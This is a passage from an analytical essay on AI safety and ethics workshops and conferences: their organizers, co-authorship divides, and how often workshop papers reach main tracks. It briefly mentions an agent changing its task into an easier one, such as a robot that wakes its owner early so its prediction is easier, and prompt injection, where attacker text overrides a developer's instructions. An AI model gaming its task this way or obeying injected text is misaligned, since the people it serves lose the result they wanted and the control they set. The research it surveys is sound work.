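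Krueger first took part in these workshops by submitting a paper to Safe Machine Learning, where he showed that an agent can have an incentive to change its task into an easier one. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. Krueger was an invited speaker three years later, and then helped found SoLaR.

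SoLaR had the most explicit aim of mixing communities. The 2023 workshop had 12 organizers, more than the present limit allows (Anwar, Krueger and colleagues, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, 2023). Six of them returned in 2024, when Anwar and colleagues said they wanted to promote collaboration between AI safety researchers and those working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Their choice of speakers fits this aim. Sara Hooker, who moderated the 2023 panel (NeurIPS, *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research*, 2023), and Margaret Mitchell, a panellist in 2024, both organized EvalEval.

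In 2025 the series moved to the Conference on Language Modeling, a newer and more specialized meeting. SoLaR (2025) lists talks on both a present-day use of AI and a long-term danger for the same day. Yulia Tsvetkov's talk is on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care, and Duvenaud's is on how institutions and states might seek power after AGI.

### Two careers

Steinhardt links the first reliability workshops to the interpretability community, though as a speaker there rather than an organizer. He organized the reliability workshops in 2016 while at Stanford, then helped run two security workshops, reviewed for Safe Machine Learning and, after moving to Berkeley, organized the ML Safety Workshop. In 2024 he co-founded the non-profit Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, who gave a keynote at the interpretability workshop the following year. At a NeurIPS workshop that December, Steinhardt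 gave a talk on using AI to understand AI and joined a panel with Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger, two organizers of the interpretability series (NeurIPS lists both sessions).

Dan Hendrycks helped organize the Uncertainty and Robustness workshops while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, advised by Steinhardt and Dawn Song. Hendrycks writes in his biography in *ML Safety* that he became director of the Center for AI Safety after his PhD. The position gave him a staff and a prize budget for the ML Safety Workshop in 2022.

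The workshop's five organizers came from Berkeley, Google, DeepMind and a non-profit, but most of them had worked together before. They included Hendrycks and both of his former advisers. Nicholas Carlini had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks and Steinhardt the year before (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), and the workshop's themes matched that research agenda. Only Krakovna had neither advised Hendrycks nor co-written the agenda. These ties probably made the event easier to organize, but they also meant that people with a different idea of safety had little say in its scope.

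Song provided one link to security research. In 2021 she helped run an ICLR workshop on security and safety with Bo Li, who spoke at the ML Safety Workshop the next year. The ICLR workshop's organizers distinguished security research on worst-case attacks from safety research on constraints, such as a rule that self-driving cars must not hit pedestrians (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*).

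Some of these people also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt thanked it for supporting the Barcelona workshop in 2016, and it later supported Hendrycks's doctoral work through a fellowship, and then his centre. Another future host, Adam Gleave, reviewed for Safe Machine Learning as a Berkeley researcher before he ran FAR.AI and its Alignment Workshops.

A few well-connected people can start new venues quickly because they already know whom to invite. The drawback is that the same people may be deciding who is worth inviting to several workshops with different names.

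### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of mixing than a shared panel, since people who write a paper together have usually worked together for months. For the main study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the main language-processing conferences and specialist meetings such as FAccT.

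They first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also returned many unrelated ones. So they had a language model read the matches and remove those, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are about safety. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. The 2,874 papers that score 1 are "pure safety", the 2,959 that score 0 are "pure ethics", and the other 609 are mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by combining that author's papers, then studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

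They report that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. These two are lower because each includes all the links between the communities but only one community's internal links. All three percentages fit a network in which, out of every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. If the same people had co-authored at random, about 490 links would have joined the two communities, nearly three times as many.

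The labels exaggerate the divide, though. Someone whose papers are all pure safety can't have co-written a paper with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, because that paper would have to be both. The 169 crossing links must therefore involve people with some mixed work whom the calculation assigned to one side. Such people made up 51% of the authors in the network, so it is misleading to describe the links as mostly between researchers "exclusively focused" on one subject.

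Writing a paper together also moves both authors' scores in the same direction, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, and the real network was far more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling removes both this built-in similarity and any real preference for one's own community, so the test can't distinguish the two effects. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

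A small number of authors account for much of the connection between the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links that were within a community rose from 83.1% to 89.7%.

This may be a feature of co-authorship in general rather than of the divide, since the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths with shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller's own comparison doesn't support their claim that the connections are extremely fragile. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell slightly more with shuffled labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%, and much more in a randomly rewired network, from 77.0% to 18.3%.

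Their distance figures are mixed as well. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely, so ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The study can't show what happens at most workshops, because the proceedings it used don't include non-archival papers. It also leaves out the 78% of authors who have only one paper in the set, who would include many of the newcomers a workshop might recruit. Nor does it capture influence that doesn't lead to a joint paper. A fairness researcher might change a project after a conversation at a poster and still be counted as someone who never crossed between communities.

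### Mixing with whom?

Safety researchers could be separate from ethics researchers and still be well integrated with the rest of machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides some evidence on this, using language models to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten venues. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it passed ethics (6.0%).

Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, and the other 63 (2.9%) appeared at the three ethics venues. Those venues published a similar share of all papers in the study, 2.5%, so by this measure safety researchers don't avoid them. Silva and Oduro, however, take the low number of safety papers at ethics venues as a sign of separation.

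The papers' contents are better evidence of a divide. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. About 1% of safety papers included studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, while 38% of safety papers and 2% of ethics papers examined a model's internals. To work together, a safety researcher may therefore have to learn to run interviews, and an ethics researcher may have to learn to read activations.

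Some of this difference comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro generally counted research on social bias in language models as ethics, and put the robustness of narrow models in a third category. They found that Roytburg and Miller had defined safety more broadly, to include robustness and explainability. If the definition covered all five senses of "safety" used at these conferences, much of the ethics literature would count as safety research, and the divide would fall within the safety field. Neither study covers non-archival workshops, though Silva and Oduro plan to add workshops.

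### From the committee to the audience

Having organizers from several communities doesn't ensure that those communities will submit papers or attend. The Safe Machine Learning workshop had experts on fairness and privacy on its committee and listed both subjects in its call for papers, but Krakovna counted two accepted papers on fairness and one on privacy, out of 35. Nobody recorded whether the audience of about 100 was more or less varied than the authors.

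People from different communities can also attend the same workshop without mixing. Half the audience might come for the talks on fairness and leave before the talks on alignment. Neither a headcount at the busiest moment nor a total for the day would show this.

Organizers could easily collect the most useful data by asking visitors for their main research area, whether they had worked on safety before, and which sessions they attended. At an event with 600 people, they could survey a random sample of 100 and estimate the share of newcomers to within about nine percentage points, if nearly all of them replied. NeurIPS already requires returning teams to report attendance, so it could ask for the share of newcomers on the same form.

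To learn whether newcomers stayed, someone would have to follow them for two or three years, with their permission, and check whether they published on safety or wrote papers with new co-authors. This would also require a comparison group, such as researchers from the same fields who chose a different workshop that day, because people who attend a safety workshop are probably already curious about safety, and some would have taken it up anyway.

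## What happens to workshop papers

A workshop's papers are easier to follow than its visitors, because anyone can look up whether a paper later appeared in a conference's main track. But the workshop may have contributed nothing to that later publication, so the dates need careful reading.

### Four routes

Jagielski, in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, describes how researchers in machine learning privacy and security use workshops. Most often they present preliminary work and submit a full version to a conference later, sometimes years later. Others never publish the work anywhere else, perhaps because a competitor published first or conference reviewers kept rejecting it. Jagielski never expanded one workshop paper into a conference paper because, after ChatGPT came out, it would have needed more experiments. In the remaining cases, researchers present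 a shortened version of a paper already submitted to or accepted by a conference, perhaps to reach a particular community or just as an excuse to travel.

Papers under review are worth separating from accepted ones, because the workshop can still affect them.

| Route | How the workshop could help the paper |
|---|---|
| Workshop first, main track later | Authors get criticism before they submit the full version |
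| Both under review at once | Authors can improve the final version, or the next submission if the main track rejects the paper |
| Main-track acceptance, then a workshop showing | The paper gets a specialist audience, but its acceptance was already settled |
| Workshop only | The workshop gives the work an audience and a public record |

The 2021 paper on agents that pursue the wrong goal, which ICML published a year later under a new title, took the first route. Several papers at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop took the second. The workshop's submission deadline was 30 September, two days after the deadline for ICLR 2023. On the day of the workshop, the newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* recommended a paper on how a language model works out who receives something in a sentence, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary." The paper had been submitted to ICLR more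 than two months earlier. ICLR published it in 2023, and it became one of the best-known papers in mechanistic interpretability.

The newsletter also noted that the workshop's papers were online before the event began, so readers may have found a paper without the workshop, even if it appears nowhere else.

The same newsletter described a paper reporting that debate between AI systems did not help people answer questions better. That paper has no known conference version. Negative results are often hard to publish in a main track, so researchers may hear them presented only at workshops.

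Papers published only at workshops may reach fewer readers. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that, in one sample of machine learning papers, those published at workshops received fewer citations. Technical reports showed no such pattern, so people may think less of a paper that was published only at a workshop. Weaker papers may also be more likely to stay at workshops, and the sample had known biases.

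*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) described attacks on language models and won a best-paper award at the ML Safety Workshop. An index of machine learning papers still lists it under the workshop, but it is a common reference for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a developer's instructions.

### How a workshop's rules change the count

The mechanistic interpretability workshops have changed their rules on papers accepted elsewhere. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted work under review elsewhere but refused anything already published or accepted at a peer-reviewed conference or journal. By 2026, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates welcomed papers already accepted to ICML's main conference, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unpublished work.

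Under the 2026 rules, a paper could therefore appear in the ICML proceedings and at the ICML workshop in the same week. Such a paper had been accepted to the main track first, so it doesn't show that workshop papers go on to the main track. Admitting these papers probably made the workshop better for visitors, who could see strong finished work. But there were about 200 places for in-person posters, and each finished paper took one from a project that might have gained more from criticism.

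The 2024 rule removes that problem, but a paper can still be under review at the workshop and a main conference at the same time. That year's workshop gave prizes or honourable mentions to five papers. Four of them later appeared in main tracks, three at NeurIPS in December 2024 and one at ICLR in 2025. NeurIPS's submission deadline was 22 May, a week before the workshop's, so the three NeurIPS papers had already been submitted to the main track when the workshop's reviewers first saw them. Only the ICLR paper had a main-track deadline after the workshop, which was held in July.

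The same thing could happen in 2026. Someone could submit a paper to NeurIPS on 6 May and to the workshop on 8 May, present it in Seoul on 10 July, and receive the NeurIPS decision on 24 September. An index would list the workshop version five months before the NeurIPS version, although the author had submitted the NeurIPS version first.

### What follow-up studies have measured

No published study appears to have tracked how many machine learning workshop papers, on safety or any other topic, were later formally published. The closest study, *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers* (Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud, 2017), examined 546 short papers from the 2010 and 2011 editions of two conferences, one on human-computer interaction and one on human-robot interaction. Like workshop papers, these short papers had a higher acceptance rate than full papers and were meant to attract feedback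 on early results.

Mubin and colleagues searched for each paper on Google Scholar in May 2017 and recorded every later work that cited it and shared at least one author. They found no such follow-up for 243 papers, or 45%. Because authors also cite their old papers as background, the researchers then read the follow-ups to 74 papers. Of these 131 follow-ups, 60 extended the original work, 70 only mentioned it and one republished it.

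The study supports only an upper limit on the share of papers that were extended. About 55% of papers had a follow-up, so at most about 55% had an extension that this method could find. Of the follow-ups, 46% were extensions, but multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of papers extended, because papers with more follow-ups have more chances to include an extension, and one paper had 15.

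The method would work less well for machine learning, where authors often treat a non-archival workshop paper as an early draft of the conference paper. The later version then replaces the earlier one and doesn't cite it. A good study would have to match authors and compare the papers' contents.

Incomplete records make this harder. *ResearchArcade* (2025), a dataset that links papers with their authors and reviews, found no NeurIPS papers before 2021 and no ICML papers before 2023 on OpenReview, the platform where these conferences now handle submissions. However, OpenReview gives each author a unique identifier, which helps distinguish people who share a name. Researchers who study the literature also tend to count only main-track papers. For example, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covered five leading AI conferences and excluded even the NeurIPS Datasets and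 Benchmarks track.

### Twenty safety papers

A small sample shows the problems such a study would face. The table covers the first ten papers in the Safe Machine Learning workshop's alphabetical list, *Accepted Papers*, and the first ten posters that NeurIPS lists for the ML Safety Workshop. Neither order depends on what happened to the papers afterwards. A paper counts as matched if most of its authors later published the same line of work in conference proceedings or a journal, even under another title. A paper marked "None known" may still have a later version.

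| Workshop paper | First preprint | Later publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Machine Learning, 6 May 2019** | | |
| Salman and others, limits of robustness verification | February 2019 | NeurIPS, December 2019 |
| Schlosser and others, adapting to dangerous environments | None known | None known |
| H. Chen and others, defending tree-based models | February 2019 | ICML, June 2019 |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, adversarial training | May 2019 | None known |
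| Vernekar and others, out-of-distribution detection | April 2019 | None known |
| Jha and others, detecting adversarial examples | March 2019 | None known |
| B. Kim and others, robustness and interpretability | March 2019 | None known |
| Sarafian and others, constrained policy improvement | May 2018 | IJCAI 2020 |
| Kosoy, learning to avoid traps | July 2019 | None known |
| X. Chen and others, privacy-preserving data | April 2019 | None known |
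| **ML Safety, 9 December 2022** | | |
| Turner and others, side effects | June 2022 | None known |
| Sarkar and others, attacks using reinforcement learning | None known | None known |
| Hobbhahn and others, causal understanding | None known | None known |
| Hobbhahn and others, survey on moral disagreement | None known | None known |
| Datta and Shadbolt, compressed parameter subspaces | May 2022 | None known |
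| Raman and others, theory of probabilistic robustness | November 2022 | NeurIPS, December 2023 |
| Oonishi and others, adversarial patches | None known | None known |
| Skalse and Abate, errors in inferring rewards | December 2022 | AAAI, February 2023 |
| Rando and others, Stable Diffusion's safety filter | October 2022 | None known |
| Heuillet and Durand, tracking risk | None known | ICML, July 2024 |

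Three papers from each workshop have a match, which leaves 14 of the 20 unmatched. These numbers are far too small to give a general rate, and some of the unmatched papers may have later versions. Sarkar and colleagues, for instance, later published more attacks based on reinforcement learning, and a looser definition of a match might count one of them.

Two of the six matched papers had been accepted elsewhere when their authors presented them at the workshop. ICML announced its 2019 decisions in April, about two weeks before the Safe Machine Learning workshop, and AAAI announced its decisions three weeks before the ML Safety Workshop. The other four appeared in proceedings with submission deadlines after the workshop. Salman and colleagues had only 17 days between the workshop and the deadline, enough time to act on a comment but not to run a new project.

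Searching by title is a poor way to find these matches, because four of the six papers changed theirs. Sarafian and colleagues' "Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning" lost the words "Safe and" when IJCAI published it. Heuillet and Durand's paper on tracking the risk of machine learning systems became one about confidence bounds, with another co-author. A search of main tracks for safety words would miss both and so undercount the safety research that gets through. "The Reward Hypothesis is False," the poster listed just after the sample, appeared at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2023 under a title about the limitations of Markovian rewards. Including it would have raised the ML Safety count to four of 11.

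A paper's subject may also affect its chances of reaching a main track. Krakovna listed the five papers at Safe Machine Learning that were about long-term safety or value alignment, including Kosoy's and Carey's test of quantilizers. None of the five has a known main-track version, while at least six of the other 30 papers reached the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or IJCAI. This is weak evidence that main tracks favored robustness work over alignment work. If six of the 35 papers had been chosen at random, all five alignment papers would have missed out 37% of the time. Also, one of the five proposed a market for private regulators, which suits a law or policy journal better than a machine learning conference.

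Some alignment papers were being formally published by 2022, since Skalse and Abate published both of the papers mentioned here. The known prize winners from that workshop don't suggest that an award predicts formal publication. Neither Perez and Ribeiro's paper nor the paper on side effects that the University of Oxford announced as a winner has a known later venue. The organizers gave other awards, so these two papers can't be taken to represent all the winners.

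### The rejected papers of 2014

The best large follow-up study in machine learning tracked rejected papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS 2014, which received 1,678 papers and presented 414. For *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they looked for the other 1,264 on the search engine Semantic Scholar. They accepted a match if the title was similar and the person who had submitted the paper was among the authors.

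| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 1,264 |
|---|---|---|
| Published at another venue | 427 | 34% |
| Found only as a preprint on arXiv | 177 | 14% |
| Found only as a PDF with no venue | 76 | 6% |
| Not found | 584 | 46% |

The share eventually published is between 34%, if none of the missing papers came out, and 80%, if all of them did under titles too different to match. The changed titles in the workshop sample suggest that at least some of the missing papers were published. Of the 680 papers found, 63% had been published, but those were the easiest to find.

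This figure comes from 1,264 full-length papers, on every subject in machine learning, that a main track had rejected, so it isn't a conversion rate for workshops. Workshop papers are often shorter and less finished, which should lower their rate, but a main track has already accepted some of them, which raises it. Many of the rejected papers may also have gone through workshops, but the study didn't record which.

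It is still a good reason not to credit workshops with everything that happens to a paper afterward. Authors resubmit quickly whether or not they have received new criticism. AAAI took 72 of the rejected papers, more than any other venue, and its deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out decisions.

Luck also affects whether a main track accepts a paper. In 2014, two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. The first rejected 123, and the second accepted 22 of those (18%) without any changes. When authors present a rejected paper at a workshop and another main track then accepts it, they may credit the workshop's audience for an acceptance that was due only to different reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence also found that one rejected paper had gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so a main-track decision is only a rough guide to a paper's influence.

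### Safety in the main track

Safety researchers can publish in a conference's proceedings without going through a workshop, and conferences have gradually made this easier. When authors submit a paper, they choose a subject area, which helps the conference find suitable reviewers. For its 2023 meeting, ICLR listed AI safety as one example under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning." In 2024 the area was called "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy," and in 2025 it became "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations." AAAI went further and opened special tracks, one on safe and robust AI for 2023 and one on AI alignment for 2025.

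A named area makes an alignment paper less likely to go to reviewers who have never read one, but it doesn't guarantee a sympathetic review. ICLR's label is too broad for counting alignment papers, since it also covers fairness and privacy. Silva and Oduro's classification is a better guide, and it found that safety's share of main-track papers rose sharply after 2020. The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks offered another direct route from 2021.

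Position paper tracks accept arguments that need no new experiment, which suits researchers who want to say what a field should worry about. ICML opened one in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. *NeurIPS 2025 Official Sharing* (2025), a forum post by the user root, summarizes the NeurIPS chairs' account of the first year. The chairs received about 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 that were viable. That 8% rate was about a third of the main track's, because the chairs wanted a small group of papers that would get a lot of attention. Submissions reached 969 in 2026. There is no count of how many position papers are about safety.

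Ideas can move from workshops to main conferences or the other way around. Srinivas traced an ICML 2026 position paper on explanation methods back to a workshop three years earlier. But ICML published "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" as a position paper in July 2024, five months before NeurIPS hosted the first workshop on pluralistic alignment. That workshop gave people already interested in the idea somewhere to meet.

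### Separating the workshop's effect from other growth

Safety papers became more common in main tracks while safety workshops multiplied, but the number of safety papers would have grown even without the workshops because the conferences themselves were growing. NeurIPS main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to root, and Sui and colleagues report that ICLR doubled its total number of workshops in one year. The release of ChatGPT also drew many people to language models, and some of them to studying how those models fail.

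Looking at shares removes the general growth but not the effect of ChatGPT. A better comparison would pair subjects that got a workshop with similar subjects that didn't. If papers on one subject rose from 40 to 100 after its first workshop, while papers on a comparable subject rose from 40 to 80, the workshop could account for at most about 20 of the extra 60. ICLR is the best place to try this because all its submissions have been public since 2017. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) used their abstracts to map how topics shifted up to 2024. As *PaperScorer* (2026) notes, NeurIPS and ICML post only their accepted papers on OpenReview, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers there wrote more about a subject or reviewers became more willing to accept papers on it.

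A workshop's effect on its subject's growth is hard to measure because there are few comparable subjects without workshops. Organizers propose workshops on topics that are already growing quickly, and NeurIPS now asks them to explain why the topic matters this year. These subjects would probably have grown faster anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect. The roughly 26 proposals that ICML's chairs liked but turned down in 2026 would make a much fairer comparison group, if the chairs released their titles.

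In 2026, the mechanistic interpretability workshop ran out of room and made some accepted papers virtual, which created something close to a natural experiment on individual papers. Papers just above and just below the cutoff for presenting in person should be similar in quality. In two years, someone could compare how many from each group reached a main track, leaving out any that were accepted or under review elsewhere when the workshop took them. This would show the value of presenting in person, not the value of being accepted to the workshop. With 100 papers in each group and about 40% published, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable from one edition.

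## When a workshop becomes its own conference

In 2026 the mechanistic interpretability workshop had more good papers than poster space, and some researchers called for a separate interpretability conference. Fairness researchers started their own conference in 2018, a little over three years after their first workshop at NeurIPS. It is now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and its record is the best available evidence of what a community gains and loses by leaving a larger conference.

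### From FAT/ML to FAccT

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they were responding to a White House report on big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. They asked machine learning researchers how to make a classifier accurate without discriminatory bias, and what mathematical property would make one fair. They also asked whether a classifier could stay accurate once the public knew which features it used. For example, a lender that favours people with old bank accounts learns less from an account's age once applicants know to keep old accounts open.

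mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, describes a day with "tons of nerds" at which people from law, computer science and policy exchanged ideas. When she had decided to study these questions in 2011, she knew of nobody else who was interested in them.

The workshop then met at ICML in Lille in 2015, in New York in 2016, and at KDD, a data mining conference, in Halifax in 2017. Meanwhile, other researchers started related workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency.

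In February 2018 the organizers brought these groups together at New York University's law school for a two-day conference, then named FAT* and now FAccT. The conference announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials and expected over 450 people, most of whom would not be presenting work. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who directs a data privacy laboratory, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor. One of the two best-paper awards was for a technical contribution. The other, for technical work with "an interdisciplinary lens," went to a study of software that helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania screen calls about maltreatment.

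The conference's first papers appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, which also publishes ICML's. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists that has published its papers since. The conference took the name FAccT in January 2020. The old workshop met once more after the first conference, at ICML in Stockholm in July 2018.

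### What independence brought

Submissions to FAccT have grown. FAccT (2025) reported 812 submissions, up from 725 the year before, and 218 acceptances (26.8%). FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions and 325 acceptances (33%). Neither report gives attendance, so there is no recent figure to compare with the 450 people expected in 2018.

The higher acceptance rate in 2026 was partly due to a new review process. After the first round, area chairs accepted 109 papers and requested revisions to another 304 within three and a half weeks. Reviewers then read the new versions, and 216 were accepted. Two-thirds of the accepted papers went through this revision round, which is normal at social science journals but not at NeurIPS or ICML. Some authors made every requested change and were still rejected. The program chairs recommended warning future authors that a request for revisions isn't a conditional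 acceptance.

FAccT also adapted its rules to people from outside computer science. Authors can present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, because some fields expect them to publish elsewhere. Authors chose this option for only 11 papers in 2025, about 5% of those accepted. FAccT accepts manuscripts in Word as well as LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use, although many Word users had trouble with the template. Reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers in 2025 for possible ethical problems, most often because the authors had studied people without mentioning an ethics committee's approval.

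The audience broadened quickly, while the papers changed more slowly. *Multi-disciplinary research is leading to broader perspectives on socio-technical systems*, the Finnish research institute HIIT's report on the second conference, mentions many social scientists, philosophers and legal scholars alongside the computer scientists. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classed 61% of 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10% as law. Fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics, though legal, social science and ethics papers became more common.

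By 2026, evaluation was the largest of FAccT's six subject areas, with 115 papers, compared with 30 on law and policy and 30 on normative questions. Some of the evaluation papers would probably also have suited the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track.

Mixing disciplines made papers harder to judge. Laufer and colleagues asked FAccT's authors, reviewers and organizers how well the conference had exposed them to other fields, and the average answer was 3.95 out of 5. They also asked how the reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review, and the average was 3.11. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, so neither score is precise. Some respondents wanted separate reviewer pools for each discipline. One objected that this would create silos, with papers "reviewed only by members of their own disciplines."

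Independence also let the community write lasting rules about funding and leadership. Under the by-laws of FAccT (2023), no one can join the executive committee if they share an employer with a current member, or if they and a current member both work for for-profit companies. Executive members disclose their employers, funding and financial interests for at least the previous five years. The people who raise sponsorship aim to get no more than 20% of it from any one sponsor. A workshop team could adopt similar rules, but it couldn't bind next year's team, and the conference might not accept the workshop again.

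A community that runs its own conference has to do work that a host conference would otherwise do. FAccT's submissions rose by 21% in 2026, while the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640. The conference also has to follow the rules of its publisher, ACM, which at the time of the 2026 deadline let authors use language models to edit text, if they said so, but not to write it. Some reviewers policed this policy when they should have been discussing the research.

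### What it cost in contact

In 2014, NeurIPS attendees with a spare day could drop in on FAT/ML, whereas attending FAccT now takes a separate trip. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026*, the latest edition ran in Montréal from 25 to 28 June, and ICML's tutorials began in Seoul eight days later. Probably few people went to both conferences unless they had a paper at each.

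Some respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey worried that FAccT might isolate researchers concerned with values from the main technical community. Everyone invited to take the survey had ties to FAccT, so it provides little evidence of what researchers who stayed at NeurIPS thought they had lost.

Publication records are more reassuring. Silva and Oduro found that 65.8% of the ethics papers they identified from 2020 to 2025 appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. The share at three specialist ethics conferences, including FAccT, fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

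This count includes 949 papers mainly about privacy, a subject with a long history outside FAccT. Suppose that every one of them appeared at a general conference. Leaving them out would lower the general conferences' share of the 4,226 ethics papers to

(0.658 × 4,226 − 949) / (4,226 − 949) ≈ 56%

Most of the remaining work still went to general conferences, and fairness workshops continued at NeurIPS and ICLR, so FAccT did not replace the older venues.

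However, the average combines types of research that tend to appear at different conferences. Of 254 papers focused on race, 139 (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences and only 30 (12%) at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. The rest were at language-processing conferences. Someone who reads only the proceedings of the big machine learning conferences will find plenty of fairness algorithms but little about the people most exposed to unfair algorithms. FAccT isn't necessarily to blame, since the big conferences might have rejected many of these papers, or researchers might never have written them without a suitable venue.

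Roytburg and Miller list separate conferences, funding and university departments among the things that sustain the divide between safety and ethics. Their data begin in 2020, two years after the first FAT*, so they can't compare collaboration before and after the split. Researchers may have founded separate conferences because they already rarely worked together.

### Conferences that began differently

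Other specialist conferences besides FAccT cover the social effects of AI. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same month as FAccT, as a separate conference held alongside AAAI's. Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) grew out of a workshop series on economics and computing and became a conference in 2021. The table gives Silva and Oduro's counts of the papers each conference published.

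| Conference | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 70 | 74 | 174 | 144 | 167 | 206 |
| AIES | 68 | 109 | 105 | 97 | 150 | 238 |
| EAAMO | – | 19 | 21 | 38 | 13 | 15 |

ACM also backs EAAMO, but the conference published fewer papers in 2025 than in its first year. Paper counts may understate its activity, because economists often present work at a conference and publish it later in a journal.

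The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) started as a conference, not a workshop, in February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina. Its fourth edition was held in Munich in March 2026. IEEE, an engineering society, publishes its proceedings. Its audience is mostly people who work on attacks, defences and privacy, many of whom could already publish at established computer security conferences. Roytburg and Miller collected 130 papers from SaTML and 890 from FAccT from 2020 to 2025. Even allowing for SaTML's later start, FAccT published over three times as many papers a year.

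The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met there for a summit on AI, and its second at UNESCO's headquarters a year later. The conference is meant for policymakers and civil society as well as researchers. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their study to this community, welcomed its aim of bringing safety and ethics together but noted that its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks. They suggested mixed review panels, and sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. The panels seem the safer idea, because a co-authorship rule would favour people who already have a collaborator in the other field and need the least help.

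The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) has a narrower audience. The AI Alignment Network and the company Noeon Research organized the first one in Tokyo in April 2024, with two days of talks and posters. TAIS has no formal proceedings, so it is more like an independent non-archival workshop than like FAccT. A talk there won't count as a conference paper when a researcher applies for a job.

AAAI instead kept alignment inside a general conference, opening a special track on the subject for 2025 and repeating it for 2026. Accepted papers appear in AAAI's own proceedings, so the track had a publisher, a reputation and a large audience from the start. AAAI published 3,182 main-track papers in 2025, about 24 times as many as SaTML had published in all the years Roytburg and Miller covered. However, the track lacks independence. Its chairs can recruit reviewers who know the subject, but AAAI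 decides each year which special tracks to run.

### Should interpretability have its own conference?

Supporters of an interpretability conference mainly cite the workshop's size. Arditi and colleagues expect it to become as large as a small conference if it keeps growing, and by some measures it already is. It received 801 submissions in 2026, not far below FAccT's 985, and if its reported acceptance rate is right, it accepted slightly more papers than FAccT did.

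A new conference would get fewer papers than these numbers suggest, because an archival conference couldn't take those that a main track has accepted or is reviewing. If a quarter of the workshop's submissions went to the new conference first, it would start with about 200 submissions. Accepting a quarter of those would give it 50 papers, three times as many as the first FAT* had. So there are probably enough papers to start a conference, even after allowing for the AI-written ones that inflated the 2026 total.

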